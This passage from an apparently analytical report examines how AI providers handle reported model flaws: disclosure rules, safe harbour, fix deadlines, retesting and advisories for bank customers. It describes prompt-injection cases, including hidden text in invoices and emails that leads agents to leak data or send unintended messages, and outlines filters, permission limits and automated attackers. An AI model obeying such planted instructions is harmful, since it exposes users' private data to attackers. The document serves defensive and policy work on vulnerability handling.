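A provider usually asks the finder to keep quiet while it works on a fix. In 2024 OpenAI aimed to give permission to publish within 90 days of receiving a report. Anthropic requires written permission to tell others and sets no deadline for giving it, though it lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. The researcher with the hidden-text attack could therefore tell OpenAI if its model had the same weakness, but could not tell a bank that uses Claude until Anthropic gave permission. This secrecy makes a leak less likely, but without a deadline the bank stays exposed for as long as the provider takes to reply.

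The recipient should also have to keep the report confidential. In its policy on assigning CVEs (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities), OpenAI (2025) promises to keep a report within OpenAI and "relevant partners". Under Anthropic's bounty rules, the company may share details with third parties as needed to address the vulnerability. Both policies would let a provider warn a cloud company or a bank early, but neither requires it to.

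Researchers want a safe harbour because their work can look like an attack and break a provider's terms of service. Longpre and Appel point out that the terms may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. Someone who sends a model the same poisoned invoice 200 times to measure how often the attack works could easily break such a rule.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that is, "in our sole determination", a good-faith effort within its policy. Longpre and Appel propose that the provider refrain from legal action unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules. The difference matters most in doubtful cases, where Anthropic's wording leaves the researcher relying on the company's opinion. Anthropic also doesn't extend its usual presumption of good faith to people who live in countries under US sanctions. Sanctions are a good reason not to pay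 these researchers, but a weaker reason to leave them unsure whether they may report a leak.

Anthropic's clause covers legal action but doesn't mention closing accounts. Someone who studies Claude may be more likely to lose access than to be sued, because repeated jailbreak attempts look like misuse. disclose.io, a project that publishes template clauses, offers stronger wording. Nordic Institute's *Safe Harbor* uses this wording to waive any restrictions in the institute's usage policy that would interfere with security research. If a third party takes a researcher to court, the institute also promises to make it known that the researcher followed the policy.

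OpenAI based its 2024 rules on disclose.io as well, and extended the safe harbour to research on model behaviour even though its bounty programme didn't pay for it. Anthropic's position is less clear because its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of models but welcomes reports of jailbreaks, so cautious researchers may be unsure whether they are allowed to look for them. No provider's safe harbour binds a bank, a cloud company or a public prosecutor.

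In Piao and colleagues' survey of 264 companies, 67% of the policies that mention AI offer some form of safe harbour, against 18% of those that don't. This is probably because longer, more developed policies are more likely to cover both subjects. The percentages exclude the 96 companies with no reporting channel. When those are included, only about a fifth of the companies offer a safe harbour.

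Giving credit takes a provider almost no effort, and for many researchers it is a large part of the reward. OpenAI offers to credit reporters by name or alias in any advisory or release notes it publishes. Its 2024 bounty rules limited credit to the first person whose report led to a change in code or configuration. Anthropic names finders, with their permission, in any public disclosure it makes. If a provider fixes a flaw on its own servers and publishes nothing, there is no advisory to credit the finder or inform customers.

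### Acknowledgment, decisions and appeals

The policies are more precise about acknowledgment than about anything that follows it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Aims for three business days (2025 CVE policy); "prompt initial response" (2024 bounty rules) | Within three business days |
| Decision on whether the flaw is real | Will investigate; gives no time | Will evaluate "promptly" |
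| Status updates | When there is something noteworthy, "as appropriate" | Best efforts to keep the finder updated |
| Disputed decisions | Sole discretion over priority and reward, with a detailed explanation of any downgrade (2024) | Sole discretion over whether a vulnerability exists |
| Safe harbour | Yes, including research on model behaviour (2024) | No legal action, if Anthropic judges that the research was in good faith |

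OpenAI aims to respond to reports within three days, while Anthropic promises to. Few finders will notice the difference if both companies reply on time, and the exclusions matter more. OpenAI's three-day aim doesn't apply to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other model safety issues, because its CVE policy doesn't cover them. Anthropic gives no separate response time for the email addresses that receive jailbreak reports.

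Piao and colleagues found a response time in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of the others. Together, these policies cover roughly a quarter of all 264 companies. The times ranged from "within 90 days" to as soon as possible. A 90-day limit is too long to help with a flaw that is leaking loan files, even if it sounds firmer.

A provider that stays silent may lose control of when a reported flaw becomes public. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, treats a vendor as non-responsive if it hasn't acknowledged a report within 15 days, and publishes details of flaws in such vendors' software after 45 days. A bank that depends on the software could then learn of the flaw on the same day as attackers, with no fix available.

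Yet an acknowledgment is little evidence that anyone has read the report, since software can send one automatically. The triage decision is much more informative because someone has to try the attack first, but neither company sets a deadline for it. The researcher with the hidden-text attack could receive an acknowledgment and then hear nothing for two months without either company breaking a promise. OpenAI's promise to share noteworthy news doesn't help much here, because there is no news to share until someone opens the report.

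Disputes are common in ordinary bug bounties, where researchers complain about severity ratings and thin feedback. They are likely to be worse for models, whose flaws can be hard to reproduce. If a provider explains a downgrade, as OpenAI promised to do, the finder at least knows what to challenge. A large public test of AI models at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference went further: participants submitted statistical evidence of flaws, and an independent panel handled disputes. A provider could do something similar on a small scale by having its safety team review cases that its security team has rejected. This would help with the payslip attack, which one team might dismiss as a content issue and the other might recognise as fraud.

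### When several providers have the same flaw

Everything so far assumes one finder and one provider. But as Longpre and Appel note, a flaw in one general-purpose model is often present in similar ones. Suppose the hidden-text attack works on models from three companies, and the researcher tells only the first. That company fixes its model in ten days and publishes an advisory. Attackers read it and try the attack on the other two models, whose developers don't know about it. A bank that uses one of those models is worse off than before the report. To avoid this, all three companies need to learn of the flaw at about the same time and agree on when to publish.

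Notifying every affected provider doesn't guarantee that they will act. Piao and colleagues describe a case in which researchers showed that a single invisible character could disrupt several companies' commercial language models. Their report got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, 2025) makes three proposals. The first is a standard flaw report for researchers, with a checklist for testing in good faith. The report records the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks, along with tags that help a recipient decide what to fix first. The second is for providers to run dedicated flaw-reporting programmes with a broad scope, a safe harbour and bounties for flaws beyond security. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report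 to everyone affected, set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it.

Under the proposal, the centre would notify groups including model developers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies, and would tell the public later. Banks aren't named, although a bank that builds its own assistant on a model could reasonably count as an app developer. A bank that buys a finished product would have to rely on its supplier to inform it. Longpre and Appel concede that nobody has a full list of the products that contain a given model, so even a well-run centre would miss some of the companies affected.

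FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, puts part of this into practice. To design it, they compared the 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, between June and August 2025. They identified five problems:

- Researchers have trouble finding the right channel.
- Scope is unclear, and each system sorts flaws into its own categories.
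- Forms ask for very different information and often omit what triage staff need.
- Recipients seldom share reports in a form that others can use.
- Almost no system explains what to do with material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated.

The forms vary widely in length. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, four of them compulsory. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US research organisation MITRE, had 53, with 15 compulsory. Google's AI bounty form had 10 to 12. Researchers wanted short forms and recipients wanted full ones, both for good reasons. A finder who has to complete three long forms about one flaw may stop after the first.

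FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, FLARE-AI stops the ordinary report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can complete up to 30. The finished report is a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can only download it or also send it to several recipients at once, and FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. The researcher reporting the hidden-text attack would describe it once and select all three developers and CERT/CC.

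FLARE-AI helps more with delivering reports than with timing their publication. It doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves. Coordinators such as CERT/CC still have to get three competitors to agree on a publication date.

Providers have done more to help develop FLARE-AI than to adopt it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed. Longpre and colleagues say that several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it, but give no figures for reports sent or flaws fixed, and leave its effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. In May 2026 Anthropic was still directing finders to its own HackerOne programme.

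### More reports than anyone can read

Making reporting easier also makes it easier to send bad reports. If someone sends an AI-written report of an imaginary flaw to ten companies, ten triage teams have to deal with it. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood a shared system.

Ordinary bug bounties already struggle with the number of reports they receive. The open-source project curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026 for this reason, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), and HackerOne later paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software. Some reports are fabricated, and correct ones arrive faster than maintainers can fix the flaws.

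Google, the largest company to close a channel, stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. Its notice blamed a sharp increase in automated submissions, most of them invalid, as Poireault reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Google still accepts reports about the supply chain of its open-source projects, will process the reports it already has, and expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Flaws in open-source projects closely tied to Google's AI products go to its separate AI programme, so researchers can still report flaws in Gemini. But Google also encouraged researchers to look for flaws that qualify under its other programmes, so some of the automated submissions may move to those programmes.

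Google had tried a milder remedy in March. Some reports contained invented accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, while others described real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped rewarding certain minor flaws. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) is less accurate. It says Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but the rule it quotes only requires better proof. Google suspended product reports seven months after the change, so the stricter rule evidently wasn't enough.

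A flood of invalid reports can delay fixes even when the number of valid reports rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a team spends two hours on each report and receives 120 a year, of which 20 are valid. That takes 240 hours, or 12 for each valid report. If AI tools increase the total to 1,200, of which 24 are valid, the team needs 2,400 hours, or 100 for each valid report. If the team doesn't grow, valid reports wait in the queue with the rest, which delays the fix for the bank. The provider can still meet a three-day target for acknowledgment because those replies are automatic.

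Requiring proof is the most common response. Anthropic's May 2026 rules require a working proof of concept and let the company close unproven reports written by AI or produced by automated scanners. This moves work from the triage team to the finder, who is better placed to do it, and is little burden to a careful researcher. It disadvantages people who have seen a real flaw but can't reproduce it. A bank employee whose AI assistant once displayed another company's loan agreement has no proof of concept, and shouldn't try to make one. For intermittent flaws, a provider could accept a session identifier, or a count of attempts and successes, instead of a demonstration that works every time.

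Another remedy is to group reports by their underlying cause. In the same rules, Anthropic says it is working on a broader fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, which is supposed to ask the user before running a command. It will probably close new reports as duplicates if the broader fix will cover them. This saves a great deal of repeated work, although staff may mistake a new flaw for a known one. Banks whose programmers use Claude Code can also learn from this public notice that the prompt has known weaknesses, before any advisory is published.

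Providers can also change what they pay for reports. heise online's *Due to AI* reported that the software company Nextcloud had temporarily stopped paying for reports but continued to accept them. This removes the incentive to submit hundreds of guesses, but also some of the incentive for a skilled researcher to spend a month on a difficult attack. Google is instead trying to pay for better work. According to SecurityWeek, it expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, though individual rewards may fall.

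A refundable fee would deter mass submissions more directly. With a $50 deposit, someone who sent 200 machine-written reports would risk $10,000, while a researcher with one good finding would get the $50 back. But a card payment would make anonymity difficult, and some people can't easily pay a US company. Most people who come across a flaw at work would not bother to report it. A fee might suit a bounty, where the finder hopes to earn money, but charging one at a provider's only reporting channel would be a mistake.

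## Committing to a fix, and testing whether it worked

Once a provider's staff have reproduced a flaw, they have to decide what to change. In ordinary software, this is usually a particular piece of code. For example, on 16 December 2025, OpenAI received a report that an attacker could insert commands into Codex, its programming tool, through the field for a branch name, which labels one line of work in a software project. OpenAI had patched the flaw by 5 February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). The usual fix for such a flaw is to make the program treat the field's contents only as a name. An engineer can then enter a name containing a command and, if the command doesn't run, be fairly confident that it won't run in future.

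When the attack is hidden text in an invoice, there is no such piece of code to correct. A model receives the employee's request and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which part came from whom. Microsoft therefore warns developers that traditional input validation, which would protect the branch-name field, isn't enough. The model follows the white text because it was trained to follow instructions, and nobody can find that behaviour among billions of learned numbers and delete it. OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), and said it is unlikely ever to be solved completely.

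OpenAI's safety bounty does not accept requests for general product improvements, according to ITPro, so a finder does better to report how the data leaks than to report that the model follows instructions from an untrusted source.

### What a provider can change

Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against hidden instructions into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which block a particular outcome every time. Most fixes a provider can make to a model are probabilistic, while most fixes to the software around it are deterministic. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large provider that already has the necessary tools.

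| Measure | Speed | Reliability | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Hours to days | Good against known wording, poor against new wording | Blocks harmless documents |
| Narrower tool permissions | Hours to days | High, for the actions they block | Users lose functions or must confirm more actions |
| Changed system instructions | Minutes to hours | Low to moderate | Can alter unrelated answers |
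| Retraining | Weeks to months | Moderate, but can help against variants | Can alter any behaviour |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours, if that version still runs | High only if that version lacks the flaw | Brings back older flaws |
| Withdrawal of a feature | Minutes to hours | Complete while the feature is off | Customers lose the feature |

Filters are the obvious first response, and they work best on crude attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers sent to OpenAI looked like a routine email about a restructuring and worked half the time in testing. Invoices are especially hard to filter because they are supposed to contain instructions, such as which account to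 pay and by when. If a bank processes 10,000 invoices a day and a filter wrongly stops 0.5% of them, staff have to check 50 a day by hand.

Changing the system instructions is even quicker. A provider can tell the model to ignore commands in documents, or mark outside text so that the model can recognise it, a technique Microsoft calls Spotlighting. But the new instructions are also only text, and the model may still follow commands in a persuasive document.

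Narrowing a model's permissions limits what it can do when it is fooled, as it sometimes will be. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which someone gets an agent to open a web address that contains private data, then reads the data in the website's logs. OpenAI considered letting agents open only well-known sites, but such sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings. Instead, the agent opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact address in public. The crawler is very unlikely to have found an address made up to carry one customer's account number. For any address the crawler has not found, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning.

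That safeguard stops one kind of leak but, as OpenAI acknowledged, doesn't make a web page's content trustworthy. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode has the same limit. It restricts network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI warns on a help page quoted by Willison (2026) that an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. A bank could use the mode to stop an injection in an invoice from leaking payment details, but an injection in a payslip could still make the model double an applicant's income in its summary.

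Retraining is the only measure here that changes how the model itself responds. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. This automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, including an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and gave the new version to every Atlas user. It didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

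Returning to an earlier version makes sense when an update caused the flaw, for example if a new model misreads percentages that the old one read correctly. It works poorly against prompt injection, since OpenAI found that older models were more vulnerable to simple attacks. Withdrawing a feature is unpopular, but the provider can always do it. If it turns off the assistant's ability to send email, the invoice attack can't email anything out, and the bank's staff go back to writing their own messages.

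### Two fixes for one weakness

The security company Radware found that an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send private data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, so a business customer's network monitoring would not have detected it. Radware (2025) reported the flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025. OpenAI told Radware that it had a fix on 3 September, 77 days later. ThaiCERT, in *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), dated the patch to early August. If that is right, OpenAI patched the flaw in about seven weeks and took roughly another month to tell Radware.

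OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding information to the web addresses it opened. On 26 September, Radware reported a new group of flaws, one of which got around that restriction completely. According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the bounty platform Bugcrowd confirmed the attack on 30 September, after Radware supplied a version that worked every time. Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again on 28 October, after Radware asked for news. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report and eleven weeks after Bugcrowd confirmed the attack.

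Radware sells protection against such attacks and tells only its own side, so OpenAI may have made partial changes that the timeline omits. Even so, companies that connected their mailboxes to ChatGPT seem to have been vulnerable to some form of this attack for about six months, whether or not anyone used it.

Microsoft took longer to fix two flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of its assistant. The Next Web reported the dates for the first, Reprompt, and Sri Lanka CERT reported those for the second in *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*.

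| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Finder told on 3 September 2025 | 77 days at most |
| ZombieAgent, in ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| Command injection in Codex | 16 December 2025 | By 5 February 2026 | 51 days at most |
| Reprompt, in Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch, in Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

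The five flaws aren't a fair sample of all the flaws that providers fix, because security researchers chose to publicise them. But the Codex flaw suggests that even an ordinary patch can take weeks. Similar attacks also kept coming back against Copilot, as they did against ChatGPT. The security company Varonis found both Copilot Personal flaws, and reused Reprompt's one-click method in an attack called SearchLeak, which worked on the enterprise version despite its extra guardrails.

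### What a credible commitment contains

OpenAI could reasonably have called ShadowLeak fixed in September, since the attack that Radware reported no longer worked. But a bank told this might have concluded that hidden text in an email could no longer be used to steal its data. A commitment to fix flaws is therefore worth little until the provider defines what counts as a fix.

A useful definition might read: "We call a flaw resolved when the reported attack, and new variants from a tester who knows about the fix, fail in a stated number of trials on every version we support." Anything less would count as mitigation. The provider should repeat the test after later updates, because retraining a model for another purpose can bring an old weakness back. The original finder should also have a chance to test the fix. Given that chance, the finder would probably have spotted the gap in OpenAI's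 first fix sooner than 23 days after hearing about it.

Deadlines should depend on severity, and it helps to set separate ones for mitigation and resolution. Gamblin, a vulnerability expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, suggested seven days for critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting and a maximum of 90 days for less serious ones. The table adapts those figures to model flaws to illustrate what a provider could promise.

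| Severity | Mitigation in place | Resolution, or a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, with attackers already using it | 7 days | 30 days |
| Other critical or high | 14 days | 90 days |
| Lower | No deadline | 90 days |

A provider can almost always meet the mitigation deadline, because it can narrow a permission or withdraw a feature within days even if it doesn't know how to retrain the model. The resolution deadline has to allow for failure, because nobody can guarantee that research will produce a fix by a set date. OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, which would meet the resolution deadline but miss the mitigation deadline by more than two months, unless it had restricted the feature in the meantime.

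If the provider decides not to fix a flaw, it should explain why, say what customers can do about it, and say when it will review the decision. Just closing the case as "won't fix" doesn't give a bank the information it needs to act. For the invoice attack, the provider might write: "We can't stop the model from sometimes obeying text in documents. Turn off automatic email when the model reads documents from outside your organisation. We will review this in six months."

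### What providers promise now

No large provider's public policy comes close to this. Anthropic promises to take "appropriate steps to address, mitigate, or remediate" a confirmed vulnerability "to the extent feasible". It also promises to make best efforts to confirm its remediation strategy "within an established timeline", but does not give the timeline. OpenAI asks finders to keep vulnerabilities confidential until "a solution or sufficient mitigation" is in place, and decides itself what is sufficient. In 2024, it promised in its bounty rules to fix validated vulnerabilities "in a timely manner". Microsoft also uses the word "timely" for its security updates, and its detailed severity scale for AI flaws sets no deadline for any level.

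Anthropic sets deadlines for publishing details of flaws it finds in other companies' software, but it sets no equivalent deadline for flaws that someone finds in its own systems. Its deadline for other companies is 90 days until 1 January 2027. From then, it will aim to publish after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target will be seven days. Vendors who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another seven if the flaw is under attack.

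Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies set no deadlines for fixes, even though they mainly cover ordinary security weaknesses, which are easier to fix on time than problems with model behaviour. The difficulty of fixing models therefore does little to justify the lack of deadlines.

Providers' main argument, which Microsoft has made for over a decade, is that publishing a flaw before it is fixed harms customers. In January 2015, Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft's planned fix, following a timeline Google had announced in advance. Microsoft (2015) objected that a vendor needs time to assess a flaw fully, design a fix and test it against other threats, and that customers would suffer from Google's decision. After researchers published six more flaws without warning in 2026, Microsoft said in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that releasing working attack code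 for an unpatched flaw is never justifiable.

OpenAI leaves its disclosure timelines open-ended, even for flaws in other people's software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need closer collaboration and more time to fix properly. OpenAI still reserves the right to publish if a vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence.

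These are good arguments against publishing an attack on a fixed date regardless of what the vendor has done, but they are much weaker against a provider's promise to fix its own product by a set date. A provider could promise to mitigate a critical flaw within 14 days and still ask the finder to stay silent until it had done so. If it missed the date, it would owe its customers an explanation, but attackers would learn nothing about how to exploit the flaw.

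A stronger objection to deadlines is that they reward shallow fixes. With three days left, a team is tempted to block the exact email in the report and close the case. Retesting with new variants of the attack would catch some of these shallow fixes. Without a deadline, though, problems can go unfixed for months. Willison observed in *The Summer of Johann* that, after 90 or 120 days, vendors still hadn't fixed an alarming number of the prompt injection problems that the researcher Johann Rehberger published in 2025.

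### How many clean tests are enough

If a provider announces that it has fixed the hidden-instruction flaw and that the attack failed in all 300 of its tests, a bank should still work out how high the attack's true success rate could be given that result.

As with the repeated invoices earlier, an attack with success rate *p* fails in all of *n* independent tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate still reasonably plausible after *n* failures, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the attack fails in all 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. An attack that still worked 1% of the time would go undetected in about one in 20 such 300-trial tests.

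An attacker who sent the bank 500 poisoned invoices, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 99.3% chance of getting at least one through. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to about 5%, but a provider needs about 30,000 trials without a successful attack to show that the rate is that low.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
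|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | About 1% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 5% |

The middle column gives the highest success rate consistent with the test results. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. One success in 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

Testing on this scale isn't very expensive. At an assumed five cents a run, 30,000 runs cost $1,500, far less than a week of a security team's time. If an agent takes hundreds of steps per run, each run might cost a dollar, and the full test $30,000. A large provider can still afford that for a critical flaw, but a bank's own team might not be able to, so the bank has good reason to ask the provider how many trials it ran.

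Attacks that survive a partial fix can also go unreported. If a fix cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 40%, the attack would fall below the 50% threshold for OpenAI's safety bounty, and a researcher who noticed that it still sometimes worked would have little financial reason to report it.

All these figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. A real attacker breaks both assumptions by learning from each failure and changing the wording. If there are 1,000 ways to phrase the hidden instruction and only one works, but it works every time, a provider that tests 300 of them at random has a 70% chance of missing it and reporting a perfect result. The attacker keeps trying until they find it, and can then use it successfully at every bank that uses the same assistant.

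Repeating the original attack 30,000 times would only show that one phrasing had stopped working. *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, in The Next Web, cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time. Coding agents usually have broad permissions, so a document assistant with fewer tools may be less vulnerable, but a bank shouldn't assume so.

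The better test is to have an attacker try to defeat the fix. OpenAI's automated attacker tries an injection in a simulator, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack for the next attempt. It has access to reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders, which gives it an advantage over real attackers, and it found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human tests or in outside reports. A provider with such a tool could report how long it attacked the fix, how many distinct approaches it tried and what the best one achieved. A bank would learn more from those results than from 300 clean trials of one email, although they wouldn't yield a neat upper bound.

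### What a fix costs the bank

A fix can stop an attack and still cause errors in a bank's other uses of the model. Suppose the provider retrains its model to ignore instructions in documents, and the invoice attack stops working. The bank also uses the model to summarise loan agreements, one of which tells the reader to disregard the rate on page 2 and use the one in the schedule at the back. The old model followed that instruction, but the retrained one might treat it as an attack and report the rate on page 2.

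Banks validate a model before relying on it by testing whether it is accurate enough for a particular job. If a fix changes the model, the earlier results no longer describe the model in use, so the bank has to repeat at least some of the tests. It needs to compare the old and new results file by file, because two versions with the same overall score can make different errors. If both versions get 970 of 1,000 loan summaries right, for example, the fix may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 25 new ones. The bank also needs to check whether the new errors fall on, say, one type of loan.

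Fixes outside the model usually require less of this work. A rule that stops the assistant from opening unknown web addresses won't change how it reads an interest rate, though it may break tasks that need those addresses. This is another reason for a provider to start with permissions and retrain later.

The bank may not know that it needs to retest anything. Microsoft updates its cloud services continuously, often without any action by customers (Microsoft, 2026). In its advisory for CoSnitch, it likewise told customers that they didn't need to do anything, because it could repair the service itself. But if a similar repair altered the model behind a lending assistant, the bank would need to retest the assistant.

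Many banks prefer to avoid such surprises by pinning a version, which means asking the provider to keep serving one dated release of a model. The bank validates that release once and can expect it to behave much the same next month. But retraining produces a new release, so a bank that has pinned the old one may not receive the fix. OpenAI could give its retrained agent to every Atlas user because it chooses which model the browser runs. It has less freedom with a bank that has pinned a version through the API. A bank that runs downloaded weights may also miss the fix, because nobody else can update its copy.

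Pinning therefore lengthens the bank's exposure by the time it takes to validate the new release. If a provider needs 81 days to produce a fix and the bank needs six weeks to validate it, the flaw stays open at that bank for 123 days. Attackers may be able to read about it during the last 42 days. An unpinned customer would be safe on day 81, but might then find that the new release had changed its loan summaries.

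Providers can make this choice easier. They can apply filters and permission limits to old releases as well as new ones, if those safeguards run on the provider's servers. They can also keep the old release available while customers test the replacement, and state which releases still have the flaw. Whether a bank gets advance notice of a change depends largely on its contract. A bank that pins a version also needs a faster validation procedure for security fixes. It could test the most important tasks first and stop the assistant from sending email until the remaining tests are done.

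## Telling customers and the public about a flaw

A bank that has pinned a model version can't start testing the repaired release until it learns the release exists and which flaw it fixes. The provider can privately warn some customers while it works on the fix, tell every customer at the same time, or publish an advisory once the fix is finished.

### Early warning and its risks

Early warning is most useful when the customer can act on it. OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. A bank that heard about the flaw on day 5 could have disconnected its mailboxes from ChatGPT for the remaining 76 days. If it heard only on day 81, it could still search its logs for stolen data, but it would be too late to prevent the theft.

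A private warning is more likely to leak as more customers receive it. If each customer had a 1% chance of letting the news out, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with 10 customers and about 87% with 200. A provider with thousands of business customers can't expect a notice to all of them to stay private. Warning only the largest customers lowers the risk, but it is unfair to a small lender that uses the same model and is no more able to repair it.

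A provider can avoid much of this conflict if its early notice gives the protective step and leaves out the attack. A notice such as "Turn off automatic email for assistants that read outside documents" hints at where to look, but doesn't give an attacker the wording that works. The provider could send it to every customer on the same day and share the details after the fix. This only works if customers control the setting. If the provider's servers are mixing up two customers' sessions, a bank can do little except stop using the service. The provider should then usually fix the flaw first and tell everyone immediately afterwards, unless the fix is slow or someone is already exploiting it.

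Microsoft privately notifies affected Azure customers before a vulnerability becomes public, according to Neowin's *Microsoft explains how it handles security updates for cloud services*. Choosing whom to warn by whether they are affected is fairer than choosing by size, but it depends on the provider knowing who is affected.

### What a bank needs to know

An advisory has to let a bank work out whether the flaw affected it, whether anyone exploited it, and what to do now. A good advisory for the hidden-text attack might contain the following.

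| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models and versions | "All releases since 3 March, including pinned ones." |
| Access routes | "Our API and both cloud services that offer the model. Downloaded weights are also affected, and you must update those yourself." |
| Exposure dates | "3 March to 23 May." |
| Signs of exploitation | "Look for requests to unfamiliar web addresses just after the model opens a PDF. We found no attacks in our logs, which go back to 23 April." |
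| Interim measures | "If you run the weights, turn off automatic email until you have updated." |
| Fix status | "Mitigated on our servers on 23 May. New variants failed in all 3,000 trials. A retrained release will follow in July." |
| Contact | "This address reaches staff who can check your account's logs." |

The bank can use the exposure dates to work out which logs to search and how far to trust a reassuring statement from the provider. In the example, the provider found no attacks, but it could check only the last month of an exposure that lasted almost twelve weeks.

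Real notices often leave these dates out. One of Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* covers a flaw that let a logged-in attacker take over a customer's cloud project. The notice gives the patch date, 11 December 2025, but not the date the exposure began. The flaw's CVE number starts with 2026, so customers probably heard about it at least three weeks after the patch.

The notice also tells customers that they don't need to do anything, which is true only of the repair. In May 2026, Microsoft published eight critical advisories for its cloud services on one day, five of them with the maximum severity score of 10. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that customers still had to work out whether the flaws had exposed them and whether to review their logs. Its example is a regional bank whose lending team builds a public loan-application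 site with Microsoft's Power Pages, possibly without telling the security team. Microsoft can repair Power Pages, but only the bank can find out that the site exists and limit which records the site can reach.

Customers also have to trust a provider's account of when it learned of a flaw. Anthropic uses a method that could partly address this, though it uses it for flaws it finds in other people's software. Before publishing the details of a finding, it lists a hash, which is a code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone check later that the text hasn't changed. A provider could publish dated hashes of the reports it receives about its own models, so that customers could later verify when it knew of a flaw.

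### How CVE identifiers work

A CVE gives a vulnerability one name that a bank, its suppliers and its scanning software can all use. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out who may assign one. A numbering authority is an organisation that the programme allows to assign CVEs within an agreed scope. Many are suppliers that cover their own products.

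A finder who wants a CVE number must first ask the authority with the most appropriate scope, which is usually the supplier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, has another authority assign the number. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is now a Root and appointed a new authority in July. The finished record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the weakness and link to a public source.

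A vulnerability record suits a program that customers install, because it can list the vulnerable versions and the version that fixes the flaw. But a provider can change a hosted model without changing the product's name. The rules let a record give dates instead of versions, but a bank then needs to know which release it was using on each date.

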